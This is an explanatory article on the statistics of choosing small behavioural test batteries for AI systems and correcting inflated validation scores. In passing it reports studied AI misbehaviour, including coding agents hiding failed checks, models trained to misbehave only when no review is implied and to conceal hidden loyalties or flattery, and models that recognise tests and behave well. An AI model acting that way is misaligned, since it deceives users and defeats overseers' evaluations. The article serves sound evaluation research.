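# Choosing a small set of behavioural tests for AI systems and correcting its inflated validation scores

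## Why a battery chosen from a large pool looks better than it is

Developers, government institutes and outside auditors test AI systems for misbehaviour by giving them prompts or staged scenarios and scoring what they do. For example, a test might check whether a chat model helps with a harmful request, or whether a coding agent reports or hides a check it could not pass. A *probe* is one such prompt or scenario together with its scoring rule. (Researchers also use the word for a classifier that reads a model's internal activations.) The *pool* of candidate probes can run to thousands, and running all of them on every new system takes time and money. Evaluators therefore look for a *battery*, a small set of probes that tests a system nearly as well as the whole pool.

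In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks containing 5,255 items in total. For several of the benchmarks, about ten items, chosen one at a time based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to recover the full score at 1 to 3 per cent of the cost.

Evaluators often choose a battery using systems they have already examined. They pick the probes that best separated the misbehaving systems from the rest, then report how well those probes separate the same systems. The reported figure is too high, even without any cheating. A probe can separate sixty systems well because it is sensitive to whatever makes some of them misbehave, or because the answers happened to fall that way by chance. Ranking probes by how well they separate favours both kinds, and separation that arose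 by chance does not carry over to new systems.

### The response matrix and the criterion

*AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook by Truong and Koyejo (2025), starts from the *response matrix*, a table with one row for each system and one column for each item. Each entry records how that system did on that item, as 1, 0 or a fraction, and is blank if nobody ran the system on the item. In tests of agents, a row usually represents a model together with its scaffold, the software that lets the model plan, call tools and recover from errors, because the scaffold accounts for a good part of the result.

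The matrices that AI evaluators work with tend to have few rows, one for each model, and very many columns, one for each question or task. Truong and Koyejo's examples include MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, with 48 models and 12,257 questions, and WebArena, a test of web navigation, with 14 systems and 812 tasks. Human testing usually has the opposite shape, with thousands of people and far fewer questions. Having more columns increases the chance that some questions will look good by luck, and having fewer rows increases how much better than their true value they can look.

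The matrix alone does not show which systems misbehave, so the evaluator also needs a *criterion*, the outcome that the battery should predict, measured separately from the battery. In an invented example, an evaluator has 60 AI systems in 12 families of five, where a family is a group of systems that share a developer, a base model or a training lineage. Investigators have labelled 30 of the 60 as misbehaving, using evidence independent of the probes. The evaluator wants to choose ten probes from 500 candidates. Her response matrix has 30,000 entries, and her criterion is one more column of 60 labels.

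A battery gives each system a score, and the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well those scores match the labels. It is the share of all pairs of one misbehaving and one well-behaved system in which the misbehaving system has the higher score, with ties counting half. The invented example has 30 × 30 = 900 such pairs. A perfect battery gets an AUC of 1, and a useless one gets 0.5.

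*Apparent performance* is the AUC, or any other measure, on the same systems that the evaluator used to choose and weight the probes. *Optimism* is the excess:

$$\text{optimism} = \text{apparent performance} - \text{expected performance on new systems from the same population}$$

The definition covers only new systems of the same kind as the old ones. A battery's validation score may drop further, for other reasons, when the battery is used on a new model family or a much stronger model.

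### Difficulty and discrimination

Evaluators who rank probes often rank them by the parameters of a statistical model and not by raw correlation with the labels. The family of models they borrow, from educational testing, is *item response theory* (IRT). Its two-parameter form gives the probability that system $i$ scores 1 on probe $j$:

$$P(x_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a latent trait of the system, which the evaluator infers from the whole row of responses. A score of 1 means the system gave the bad response, so a higher $\theta$ means a stronger tendency to misbehave. The *difficulty* $b_j$ is the level of the trait at which a system gives the bad response half the time. A probe with high difficulty catches only the systems with a strong tendency to misbehave. *Discrimination*, $a_j$, is how steeply the probability of the bad response changes around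 that level.

Two probes can have the same difficulty, 1, but different discriminations. If the discrimination is 2, systems with $\theta$ of 0, 1 and 2 give the bad response with probability 12, 50 and 88 per cent. If it is 0.5, the probabilities are 38, 50 and 62 per cent, so we learn little from one answer to such a probe. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues score the safe response as 1, so their trait runs from unsafe to safe, but the algebra is the same.

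The Rasch model is a simpler version in which every probe has the same discrimination. Truong and Koyejo prove that, under this model, the number of 1s contains all the information the responses provide about $\theta$. When discriminations differ, the count loses some of that information, and a better score gives more weight to probes with higher discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within each of their eight benchmarks, which is a good reason both to choose probes and to weight them.

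The same group explain why this is dangerous when the matrix covers few systems. Suppose a probe splits the observed systems perfectly, with every system above some level of the trait failing it and every system below passing. The steeper the fitted curve, the better it matches the data, so the estimate of $a_j$ grows without bound. This rarely happens by chance with thousands of test-takers, but with a few dozen systems and thousands of probes, a list sorted by estimated discrimination will have many such probes near the top. Discrimination is also relative to $\theta$, whatever trait the pool as a whole measures, so a probe can discriminate sharply on a trait that has little to do with the criterion.

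### Where luck gets in

Choosing the probes is usually the largest, though not the only, source of optimism, because the evaluator compares hundreds of candidates and keeps the few with the best results.

Fitting weights also inflates the score, even when nobody selected the probes. Suppose the invented evaluator had settled on ten probes in advance, all of them pure noise, and used the 60 systems only to fit a weight for each probe by linear regression. The regression would fit the weights to chance patterns in the sample and explain, on average, 10/59 of the variation in the labels, or 17 per cent. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.41 and an apparent AUC of about 0.74.

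The last source of optimism is the choice of cutoff above which a score counts as an alarm. If a score is pure noise and the evaluator sets the cutoff wherever it works best on her 60 systems, she will classify about 57 per cent of them correctly on average, compared with 50 per cent by tossing a coin. The AUC is unaffected because it depends only on the order of the scores. But if she reports accuracy or a false-alarm rate at a cutoff she tuned on the same data, this optimism adds to that from the other sources.

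All of these steps use the labels, and an honest correction has to repeat each of them, which is the idea behind bootstrap correction.

### Five hundred probes of pure noise

To see how much choosing alone can inflate the AUC, suppose all 500 probes in the invented example are noise, so that each response is independent of the label of the system that gave it and of every other response. Any battery from this pool then has a true AUC of 0.5. The evaluator, who does not know this, computes each probe's correlation with the labels, keeps the ten probes with the highest correlations, puts their responses on a common scale and adds them up with equal weights and no cutoff.

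Across $n$ independent systems, the correlation between a noise probe and the labels averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. For 60 systems, that is about 0.13.

The ten best probes out of 500 are the top 2 per cent. In a normal distribution, the top 2 per cent begins 2.05 standard deviations above the mean and averages about 2.4 standard deviations above it. The ten chosen probes therefore correlate with the labels at about 2.4 × 0.13 = 0.31 on average. A yes-or-no probe would have this correlation if about 20 of the 30 misbehaving systems gave the bad response and only 11 of the 30 well-behaved ones did, so it would look respectable to the evaluator.

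*The sum.* Each chosen probe consists of a part that lines up with the labels and a remainder that does not. The aligned parts all point the same way, because the evaluator selected for exactly that, while the remainders are unrelated to one another and partly cancel. Two chosen probes have only their alignment with the labels in common, so they correlate with each other at about $r^2$, or 0.10. For $k$ probes, each with correlation $r$, the sum correlates with the labels at

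$$R = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)r^2}} = \frac{0.31 \times 3.16}{\sqrt{1+9 \times 0.096}} \approx 0.72$$

If two groups are the same size, a correlation of $R$ means that their averages are $d = 2R/\sqrt{1-R^2}$ within-group standard deviations apart, which is about 2.1 here. If the scores in each group are also roughly normal with equal spread, the AUC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives $\Phi(1.47)$, or about 0.93.

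The true AUC is 0.5, so the optimism is 0.43. The battery appears to rank 93 pairs in 100 correctly but actually does no better than chance. The apparent AUC rises as probes are added. The best single probe of the 500 would reach only about 0.73, and the other nine noise probes account for the rest of the increase.

The following results use the same calculation for other pool and sample sizes, with ten noise probes chosen and a true AUC of 0.5 in every case.

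| Systems | Probes in pool | Mean correlation of chosen ten | Correlation of their sum | Apparent AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 500 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 60 | 5,000 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 500 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.63 |

These figures are approximate. The derivation treats sample correlations as normal, which overstates the extremes a little when the pool is very large, and it gives all ten probes the same average correlation. It also describes an average, around which single runs would scatter by two or three hundredths of AUC. The assumptions that probes and systems are independent matter more. Real probes overlap, which reduces the inflation. If the 500 probes were really 50 prompts in ten near-identical wordings each, the best ten would be ten copies of one prompt, and the apparent AUC would be nearer 0.67.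 Real systems also overlap, which increases the inflation. If the five members of each family answered alike and carried the same label, the 60 rows would hold only 12 independent cases, and chance correlations would have a standard deviation of 0.30 instead of 0.13. Ten probes chosen from 500 would then separate the labels almost perfectly.

A real pool is probably not pure noise, because people write probes for a reason. Suppose that in the invented example the probes' true correlations with the labels vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. The measured correlations then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.10^2+0.13^2}$, or 0.16, and the best ten average 0.40 in the sample. Only $0.10^2/(0.10^2+0.13^2)$ of that, or 37 per cent, is real, so their true correlations average 0.15. If the probes are otherwise unrelated, the battery's apparent AUC is 0.97 and its true AUC is about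 0.75. The gap between the two is half what it was with pure noise. But the apparent AUC with pure noise was already 0.93, so this figure hardly helps the evaluator tell a useful battery from a worthless one.

### How psychologists met the problem

Edward Cureton, an American psychometrician, demonstrated this in 1950 with a test that could not have worked. In *Validity, Reliability and Baloney*, he took the grades of 29 students and a set of 85 numbered tags. For each student he shook the tags, spilled them on a table, and counted each tag that landed number side up as an item the student had passed. He then ran a standard item analysis, kept the 24 tags whose landings correlated most strongly with the grades, positively or negatively, and scored the same 29 students on them. The test correlated with the grades at 0.82. The formula given above for the sum predicts 0.84 for 24 items chosen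 in either direction from 85 with 29 people. Cureton dismissed as baloney any validity figure computed on the same sample as the item analysis.

A year later *Educational and Psychological Measurement*, which had printed his paper, published a symposium on cross-validation, the practice of scoring a test on people whose data were not used to build it. In the opening paper, Charles Mosier distinguished between a new sample from the same population and a sample from a different population. Evaluators of AI systems now make the same distinction between internal and external validation.

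Researchers were still making this mistake nearly sixty years later. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) asked why so many brain-imaging papers reported correlations of 0.8 or more between personality measures and brain activity, higher than the reliability of either measurement should allow. They wrote to the researchers behind 55 papers and got details on 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated the personality measure with every voxel (a small cube of the brain image), kept the voxels with high correlations, and then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. This is the same procedure the evaluator uses, with voxels in place of probes and people in place of systems. Vul and colleagues simulated it 1,000 times on noise, with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels, and got very high correlations. They also correlated temperature readings from an Alaskan weather station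 with 3,315 stocks over ten trading days, kept the stocks that matched best, and reported a correlation of −0.87.

Two of their observations apply directly to batteries. After selection, even noise can form a convincing slope on a scatter plot, so plotting the data is no safeguard. A stricter significance test doesn't correct the inflated correlation either. In the invented example, the usual correction for 500 comparisons would require a correlation of about 0.48 before the evaluator accepted any single probe, and a pool of pure noise would rarely produce one. That protects her from claiming an effect where there is none, but the effects that pass are still overstated because they are the luckiest measurements.

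In their *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”* (2009), Vul and colleagues reported that even the defenders of the surveyed papers accepted that the correlations were inflated, though they disputed by how much. Matthew Lieberman and others had objected that the average study had 18 subjects and that noise alone would seldom produce a correlation of 0.8 with so many. Vul and colleagues answered that the studies reporting 0.8 averaged 12 subjects. They knew of only one reanalysis that measured the inflation. Russell Poldrack and Jeanette Mumford had recomputed a correlation of about 0.81 using separate runs of data for selection and measurement, and it fell to about 0.56, which cut the shared variation from 66 per cent to 31. One case cannot show how inflated the literature was overall, and Vul and colleagues argued that no outsider could work out the inflation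 of a particular result, because it depends on the true effect and the noise, neither of which a reader can see. An evaluator who has the full response matrix is better placed to estimate the inflation.

One commentary, *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009), described the problem as ordinary selection bias, neither new nor specific to brain imaging. A later article in the same journal, *Voodoo Correlations Are Everywhere*, argued that researchers also choose stimuli, task settings and favourable conditions to enlarge their effects, just as they choose voxels. The same concern applies to probes, which are more or less made up of stimuli and task settings.

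### The same bias in current AI work

The clearest recent measurements come from a related problem, the selection of prompt programs (the instructions that steer a language model through a task). In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (October 2026), Hu and Tang examined systems that improve themselves by proposing changes to their own instructions and keeping whatever scores better on a small set of test items. An evaluator selecting probes faces the same statistical problem, except that the candidates are probes instead of programs and the noise comes from having few systems instead of few items.

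One of the tools Hu and Tang tested is GEPA, a prompt optimiser. It uses a language model to read a program's failures and rewrite its instructions, then returns the version with the best score on a validation set that it reuses throughout the run. Hu and Tang held out 600 other items to measure the real gain. They started GEPA from the best program it had already found, which left little room for improvement, and gave it 16 validation items. Validation scores rose by 25.0 percentage points on each of two tasks, TREC (sorting questions by type) and Banking77 (sorting bank customers' queries by intent), but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points respectively. With 256 validation items, the validation gains shrank to 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9 points.

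In runs from a plain starting program, the reported gains were partly real and partly luck. With 16 items, GEPA reported a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, about twice the real gain of 19.2. On Banking77 it reported 18.8 points when the real gain was 1.2. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model could already mostly solve, it reported a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was slightly worse than the one it replaced. Nobody could have worked out from the reported gains alone which was half real and which was imaginary.

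These numbers measure how much the validation scores GEPA uses for selection overstate performance. They do not cast doubt on the gains that GEPA's developers published, which were measured on separate test sets. The models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the tasks had fixed right answers. The pattern also appeared in a pre-registered experiment without GEPA, which used simple loops that kept a change only if it raised the score. There, the final score on the selection items exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

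Hu and Tang model a single round of selection much as the noise calculation above does. The predicted overstatement is the noisy share of the measured differences, times their spread, times the expected largest of $K$ standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. That last factor corresponds to the 2.4 in the invented example. The model matched the average overstatement of first-round changes in their own loops (9.0 points predicted and 9.1 observed with 16 items), although predictions for individual settings were off by several points. For GEPA, the model's predictions were too low where the overstatement was large, with the observed values 1.1 to 1.9 times those predicted. GEPA also uses its validation set to decide which candidates stay in its pool, and a formula for one round of selection does not count those earlier choices. The same problem arises when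 an evaluator drops dull probes after a first look at the data and later ranks the survivors on the same data.

Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions of their loops on 64 items they had not used for selection. This removed the bias, or average error, in the reported gain. The typical error of a single estimate (its root mean square) fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains. Hu and Tang could draw new items from an existing dataset, but the evaluator with 60 labelled systems would need new AI systems and would have to investigate whether each one misbehaves.

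## Deciding what the battery must predict and collecting the data

An evaluator may want a battery as a short substitute for the whole pool, so that ten probes give nearly the same score as all 500. Or she may want it to predict misbehaviour outside the pool, such as a coding agent hiding a failed check from its user. A substitute requires only the response matrix, but predicting misbehaviour also requires labels for that misbehaviour, which are usually the hardest data to get.

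### Reproducing the pool or predicting misbehaviour

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built short tests to substitute for a full benchmark. They chose items using a random 75 per cent of their models, compared the short test with the full score on the other 25 per cent, and repeated this over 20 random splits. On the unseen models, a fixed set of 25 items measured *refusal strictness* (how readily a model refuses requests) with a typical error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random sets of 25. They warn that a reduced test shows only that fewer items can reproduce the benchmark, not that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

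The invented example makes the difference concrete. Suppose 480 of the 500 probes are harmful requests and the other 20 give a coding agent a check it cannot pass. The labels record whether a system hides failed checks in real work. The pool score then mostly measures compliance with harmful requests, and suppose it correlates with the labels at only 0.2. The evaluator finds ten probes whose total correlates with the pool score at 0.95, an excellent substitute. If $b$ is the battery, $p$ the pool score and $c$ the criterion, the battery's correlation with the criterion must lie in the range

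$$r_{bc} = r_{bp}\,r_{pc} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{bp}^2)(1-r_{pc}^2)}$$

which here runs from −0.12 to 0.50. If the battery's departures from the pool score have nothing to do with the labels, the correlation is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, for an AUC of about 0.61. Ten of the 20 coding probes might predict the labels far better, but they make up so little of the pool score that a search for a good substitute would probably pass them over.

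An evaluator can't assume that a score for one kind of misbehaviour will predict another, because the evidence is mixed on whether misbehaviour is a single trait. If it were, almost any sound pool would predict almost any kind of misbehaviour. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found some support for a single trait when they put 24 models from nine providers through 904 scenarios. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on the others, except that they tended to do worse on self-preservation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, with 134 models, found that one factor explained only 47 per cent of the variance and fitted badly, and that truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Differences in judging may explain part of the disagreement. Petrova and Burden used one language model to judge every scenario, which could make the categories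 look more alike, while the eight benchmarks in the other study came with different judges, which could make them look less alike.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, list other reasons to distrust a total score. It depends on the mix of situations in the benchmark, those situations are often hypothetical with nothing at stake, and a model may score well only because it is incapable of the bad behaviour. They also point out that many tendencies are harmful both when too strong and when too weak. For example, a model can be too reckless for one task and too timid for another.

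An evaluator who wants only a substitute still has to check that the pool score is meaningful. OR-Bench-Hard, one of the eight benchmarks, gives higher scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful, so a model that refuses everything scores higher on the other refusal benchmarks and lower on this one. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed its scoring before averaging the eight, the rank correlation between the score on 25 randomly chosen items and the full average rose from 0.65 to 0.82. None of the item-selection methods they tried improved on random choice by as much.

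### Where labels come from

*Incident records* describe harm that has already happened. Petrova and Burden cite 233 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. They also cite the case of Air Canada, which was held legally responsible for a bereavement fare policy that its chatbot had made up. But these reports are about products, and an evaluator may be unable to find out which model, version or scaffold a product used. The number of reports also depends on how many people use a system and whether anyone complains, so a system with no recorded incidents may just have few users.

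*Agentic test environments* give every system the same opportunity to do something unsanctioned. *Propensity Inference* (2026) uses a language model to judge each result against a specific description written by a person, such as whether the model suppressed a particular message. The researchers varied 12 features of the environments, including whether the unsanctioned act would work and whether the instructions warned against misaligned behaviour. Much of the misbehaviour they saw was fairly benign. Labels from such environments depend on the settings and on the rate of bad behaviour at which the evaluator counts a system as misbehaving. These labels miss systems that recognise the test and behave well, and systems too weak to reach the point where they could misbehave.

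*Models deliberately trained to misbehave* avoid some of this, because the evaluator knows what the training was for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B. They combined 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden loyalty to Russian interests, with two ways of instilling the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. They caution that such narrow training may leave traces that make these models easier to catch than models whose misbehaviour developed more diffusely. The trained models also keep the base model's quirks, so a model trained for one bad behaviour may show another.

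Such training does not always produce the intended behaviour, so "trained to misbehave" and "misbehaves" are different labels. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller base, Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95 per cent interval for its lead over the unmodified base had to lie wholly above 20 percentage points. Seven passed, and the six that failed included the models trained to flatter, to defer to mistaken users and to favour Russia. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all their Llama versions showed the intended behaviour more than their base did, so the smaller base, the different prompts or the stricter criteria may explain the failures.

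The label "well-behaved" is no more reliable, since it usually means that investigators looked and found nothing. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answer. Ten known methods of drawing out hidden behaviour revealed signs of it no more often in these models than in five harmless controls. In AuditBench, an automated investigator with ordinary chat access and ten guesses identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58 per cent. The choice of tool also affected which behaviours the investigator found. With summaries from Petri, a tool that generates test conversations, it identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a bias about animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models,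 and a stronger one would probably miss less.

Wrong labels that have nothing to do with the battery's scores make a good battery look worse. If a share $\alpha$ of the systems labelled misbehaving in fact behave well, and a share $\beta$ of those labelled well-behaved in fact misbehave, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{observed}} = 0.5 + (1-\alpha-\beta)(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}}-0.5)$$

If an evaluator had labelled all 13 models in Kane's screen as misbehaving, and the six that failed really behaved like their base model, a perfect battery would have scored 0.77.

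### Criterion contamination

Labels can also make a bad battery look good if they agree with its scores for some reason other than the trait both are meant to capture. Psychologists call this *criterion contamination*.

One cause is prompts shared between the probes and the labels. Petrova and Burden based some of their scenarios on documented incidents. An evaluator who used those scenarios as probes and the same incidents as labels would be testing whether a system repeats what it has already done in nearly the same situation. The same thing happens when a probe is a shortened version of the agentic environment that supplied the labels.

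A shared judge is harder to notice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, and often overrated those from its own developer most, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. If one judge scores both the probes and the criterion, a system it overrates will look good on both. If the judge's leniency towards particular systems accounts for 20 per cent of the variation in each of the battery's scores and the labels, and the two are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate at 0.2, which gives a worthless battery an AUC of about 0.61. The size of the effect varies. Petrova and Burden found negligible favouritism when Claude judged Claude models using written criteria for each scenario rather than its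 own answers.

The third cause is an investigator who has seen the probe results. Suppose the battery's scores are pure noise and 30 of 60 systems misbehave, with 15 of them in the higher-scoring half and 15 in the lower. Investigators search the higher-scoring half hard and find 80 per cent of its misbehaving systems, but they search the lower half lightly and find only 40 per cent. They will label 12 high scorers and 6 low scorers as misbehaving, and the battery's AUC against those labels will be about 0.62 instead of 0.5.

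Unlike optimism, contamination will not show up when the battery is tested on new systems if the same judge scores them or the investigators again see the probe results first. The evaluator has to prevent it by measuring the criterion with different prompts and a different judge, preferably one from another developer, and by keeping the probe results from whoever assigns the labels.

### How many systems there really are

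If the evaluator in the invented example ran every probe ten times, she would have 300,000 responses but still only 60 labels. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) makes the related point that agreement between repeated runs of one model on one prompt reflects how random its replies are and does not measure how models differ.

Responses that share a prompt or a model are not fully independent evidence, though analysts often count them as if they were. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, used 8,830 responses, but the same 350 prompts recurred across eight model variants and three guardrail settings. Responses to the same prompt correlated at 0.171, so the 8,830 carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times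 too narrow. This correction accounts only for the repeated prompts. For a claim about new AI systems, the sample would be the eight variants, all from one developer.

Systems in the same family repeat one another in the same way. With $n$ systems in families of $m$, and a correlation $\rho$ between members of a family, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The denominator is the *design effect*, the factor by which similarity within families inflates the variance of an average. Each system contributes its own variance plus a share $\rho$ of that variance for each of the $m-1$ other systems in its family. With 60 systems in families of five and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 60 systems provide as much information as 20 independent ones.

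Adding systems from the same families hardly helps. If the evaluator doubled every family to ten, her 120 systems would give about as much information as 22 independent ones, compared with 40 if she reached 120 by adding 12 new families of five.

The formula is exact for an average, such as the share of systems that misbehave. For the chance correlation between a noise probe and the labels, $\rho$ is the product of two within-family correlations, one for the responses and one for the labels. The figure of 20 therefore applies to choosing probes if, for example, all members of each family share a label and their responses correlate at 0.5. Chance correlations would then have a standard deviation of about 0.23 instead of 0.13, and the ten highest among 500 noise probes would average about 0.55 instead of 0.31. If each family contains both misbehaving and well-behaved members, the product is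 near zero or negative and most of this increase disappears. Evaluators should collect such families if they can, although comparisons within 12 families are still weak evidence about a thirteenth.

Kim and colleagues studied 349 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to this rate and sharing an architecture added 7.6, with other features held equal. Accurate models agreed more with each other, even across developers, so separate families are not fully independent either. Not all relationships are public. On another leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no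 announced connection between them. These results concern factual mistakes and do not give a value of $\rho$ for misbehaviour, which the evaluator has to estimate from her own matrix.

Real families are also uneven. The study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues uses 192 models from 36 developers, which is among the largest rosters in any safety study. More than half of the models come from Alibaba (36), Mistral (19), OpenAI (17), Google (16) and Z.ai (12), while 11 developers have one each. With uneven families, $m$ in the formula becomes the family size averaged over models rather than over developers, which is 14.7 here. If models from the same developer correlated at 0.5, the 192 would carry as much information as about 24 independent models. If the families were equal in size, the figure would be 61. Giving less weight to models from large families would raise the 24 to about 51.

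A model's developer is only a rough guide to its family. The roster lists Hermes models under Nous Research and a Nemotron model under NVIDIA, but their names show that they descend from Meta's Llama. It also lists two DeepSeek models with Llama and Qwen in their names.

### How reliable a probe score is

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one response is a noisy measure of its tendency. The *reliability* of a probe score is the correlation, across systems, between scores from two independent runs. If a single sample has reliability $r_1$, the average of $k$ samples has reliability

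$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much a probe's reliability rises when its score is averaged over several samples. In the invented example, a probe with a reliability of 0.3 from one sample reaches 0.68 with five samples from each system and 0.81 with ten. Low reliability hides real differences, because the probe's correlation with the labels is multiplied by the square root of its reliability. If the system's true tendency correlates with the labels at 0.4, the observed correlation is on average about 0.22 with one sample, 0.33 with five and 0.36 with ten, so most of the benefit comes from the first few samples.

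Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response for each model and item, and set the sampling temperature to zero to reduce randomness. Even so, when they queried some models again, the scores changed on a median of 2.8 per cent of items in one benchmark and 25 per cent in another. The second benchmark's judge applies a threshold to a similarity measure, so a small change in wording can flip the score. One model's scores had changed on 33.6 per cent of items after two months, compared with the 2 per cent expected from ordinary variation, so the system served under that name had probably changed.

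The judge adds errors that repeated scoring does not remove. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models decide, ten times per item, whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. On the balanced half of their data, repeated ratings of the same item correlated at 0.50 to 0.93. Under the design-effect formula, ten such ratings are equivalent to 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and no number of further ratings would raise that above two. Evaluators therefore learn more by collecting a new response from the system than by having the same judge rate an old response again, which mostly repeats the first rating.

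Suppose a judge wrongly flags 10 per cent of good responses and misses 20 per cent of bad ones. A system that misbehaves 10 per cent of the time will appear to do so 17 per cent of the time, and one that misbehaves 50 per cent of the time will appear to do so 45 per cent of the time. The difference between them shrinks from 40 points to 28. In general, the fraction of the difference that remains is one minus the sum of the judge's two error rates. For the judges that Zhang and Martinez tested on balanced data with one of their prompts, that fraction ranged from 9 per cent for the smallest model to 91 per cent for the best. If the error rates are the same for every system, the order of the systems' true rates is preserved, but with more noise. If the judge is more lenient towards some systems, it can change the order, and because this leniency is consistent, the Spearman–Brown formula counts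 it as reliability.

An evaluator therefore has to check the judge against people as well as against itself. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, measures these separately and compares each judge's average over three runs with the average of an expert panel. Petrova and Burden checked their judge on 50 scenarios with five human raters each. The judge's scores correlated with the raters' at 0.84, and it agreed with them on pass, borderline or fail in 70 per cent of cases. Agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary mix, because Petrova and Burden had chosen 30 borderline cases, where people also disagreed most with each other. But the judge and the raters hardly agreed on which specific faults a response showed, so if a battery relies on one named fault, the judge has to be checked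 against people on that fault.

### What to write down before seeing results

An evaluator who tries several definitions of misbehaviour and keeps the one her probes predict best has selected the criterion as well as the probes. Kane and colleagues registered both parts of their screen in advance, so they could not lower the bar to keep a model they liked. Before she looks at how any probe relates to the labels, the evaluator should write down and date:

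- whether the battery is to reproduce the pool score or predict misbehaviour, and which misbehaviour, observed where and over what period;
- the rule that turns evidence into a label, including what happens to doubtful cases and how much searching a "well-behaved" label requires;
- which systems are eligible, with exact versions, scaffolds and dates, and which of them count as one family;
- who assigns the labels, which judge scores the criterion and which scores the probes, and what each of them may see;
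- the number of samples per probe, the sampling settings and the judge's instructions;
- the rules for dropping a probe or a system;
- the number of probes in the battery, the method of choosing and weighting them, the measure of success and the lowest value worth acting on.

The rules for dropping systems with missing scores can substantially change the sample. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 169 models with responses on all eight benchmarks, but 35 of them had at least one response that a judge had failed to score, so the factor analysis used only the other 134. If judges fail more often on strange or evasive answers, a rule like this removes the systems that give such answers, which are the ones an evaluator most wants to keep.

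An evaluator may need to change her plan because of a fault in the data that she could not have foreseen. *Distinct Profiles* separates its registered main analysis from the sensitivity analyses added after a first look at the models, so readers can give the added analyses less weight.

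## Choosing the probes

The evaluator's written plan has to name a method of choosing probes. The data a method uses largely determines how much optimism it can create. A method that uses the labels can pick up chance patterns in them, while one that uses only the responses can pick up chance patterns only in the pool score. Those patterns are a problem if the battery is meant to substitute for the pool.

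| Method | Data used | Optimism about the labels | Optimism about the pool score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by correlation with the labels | Responses and labels | Large | Little |
| Forward selection on the labels | Responses and labels | Largest | Little |
| Lasso on the labels | Responses and labels | Large | Little |
| Clustering by response pattern | Responses | Little | Moderate |
| Fisher information | Responses | Little | Moderate to large |
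| Coverage of probe texts or annotated demands | Probe texts | None | None |

Selecting probes can inflate the estimate of how well they predict the pool score as much as the estimate of how well they predict the labels. Suppose again that all 500 probes in the invented example are noise, and the evaluator keeps the ten that correlate best with the pool total across her 60 systems. By the formula for a sum of probes, the total of those ten would have a correlation of about 0.77 with the pool total in her data. On new systems the correlation would be 0.14, the same as for any ten of the 500. Probes in a real pool correlate more with one another, so the gap would be smaller.

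### Methods that use the labels

*Ranking* is the simplest method. The evaluator computes each probe's correlation with the labels and keeps the top ten. On the invented noise pool, this gives the apparent AUC of 0.93 calculated earlier. Ranking scores each probe separately, so if a good probe exists in ten wordings, the evaluator may keep all ten.

*Forward selection* starts the battery with the probe that best predicts the labels, then repeatedly adds whichever probe most improves the prediction from those already chosen, until it has ten. A second wording of a chosen probe adds almost nothing, so forward selection skips it. Evaluators add probes one at a time because there are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten probes from 500, far too many to try.

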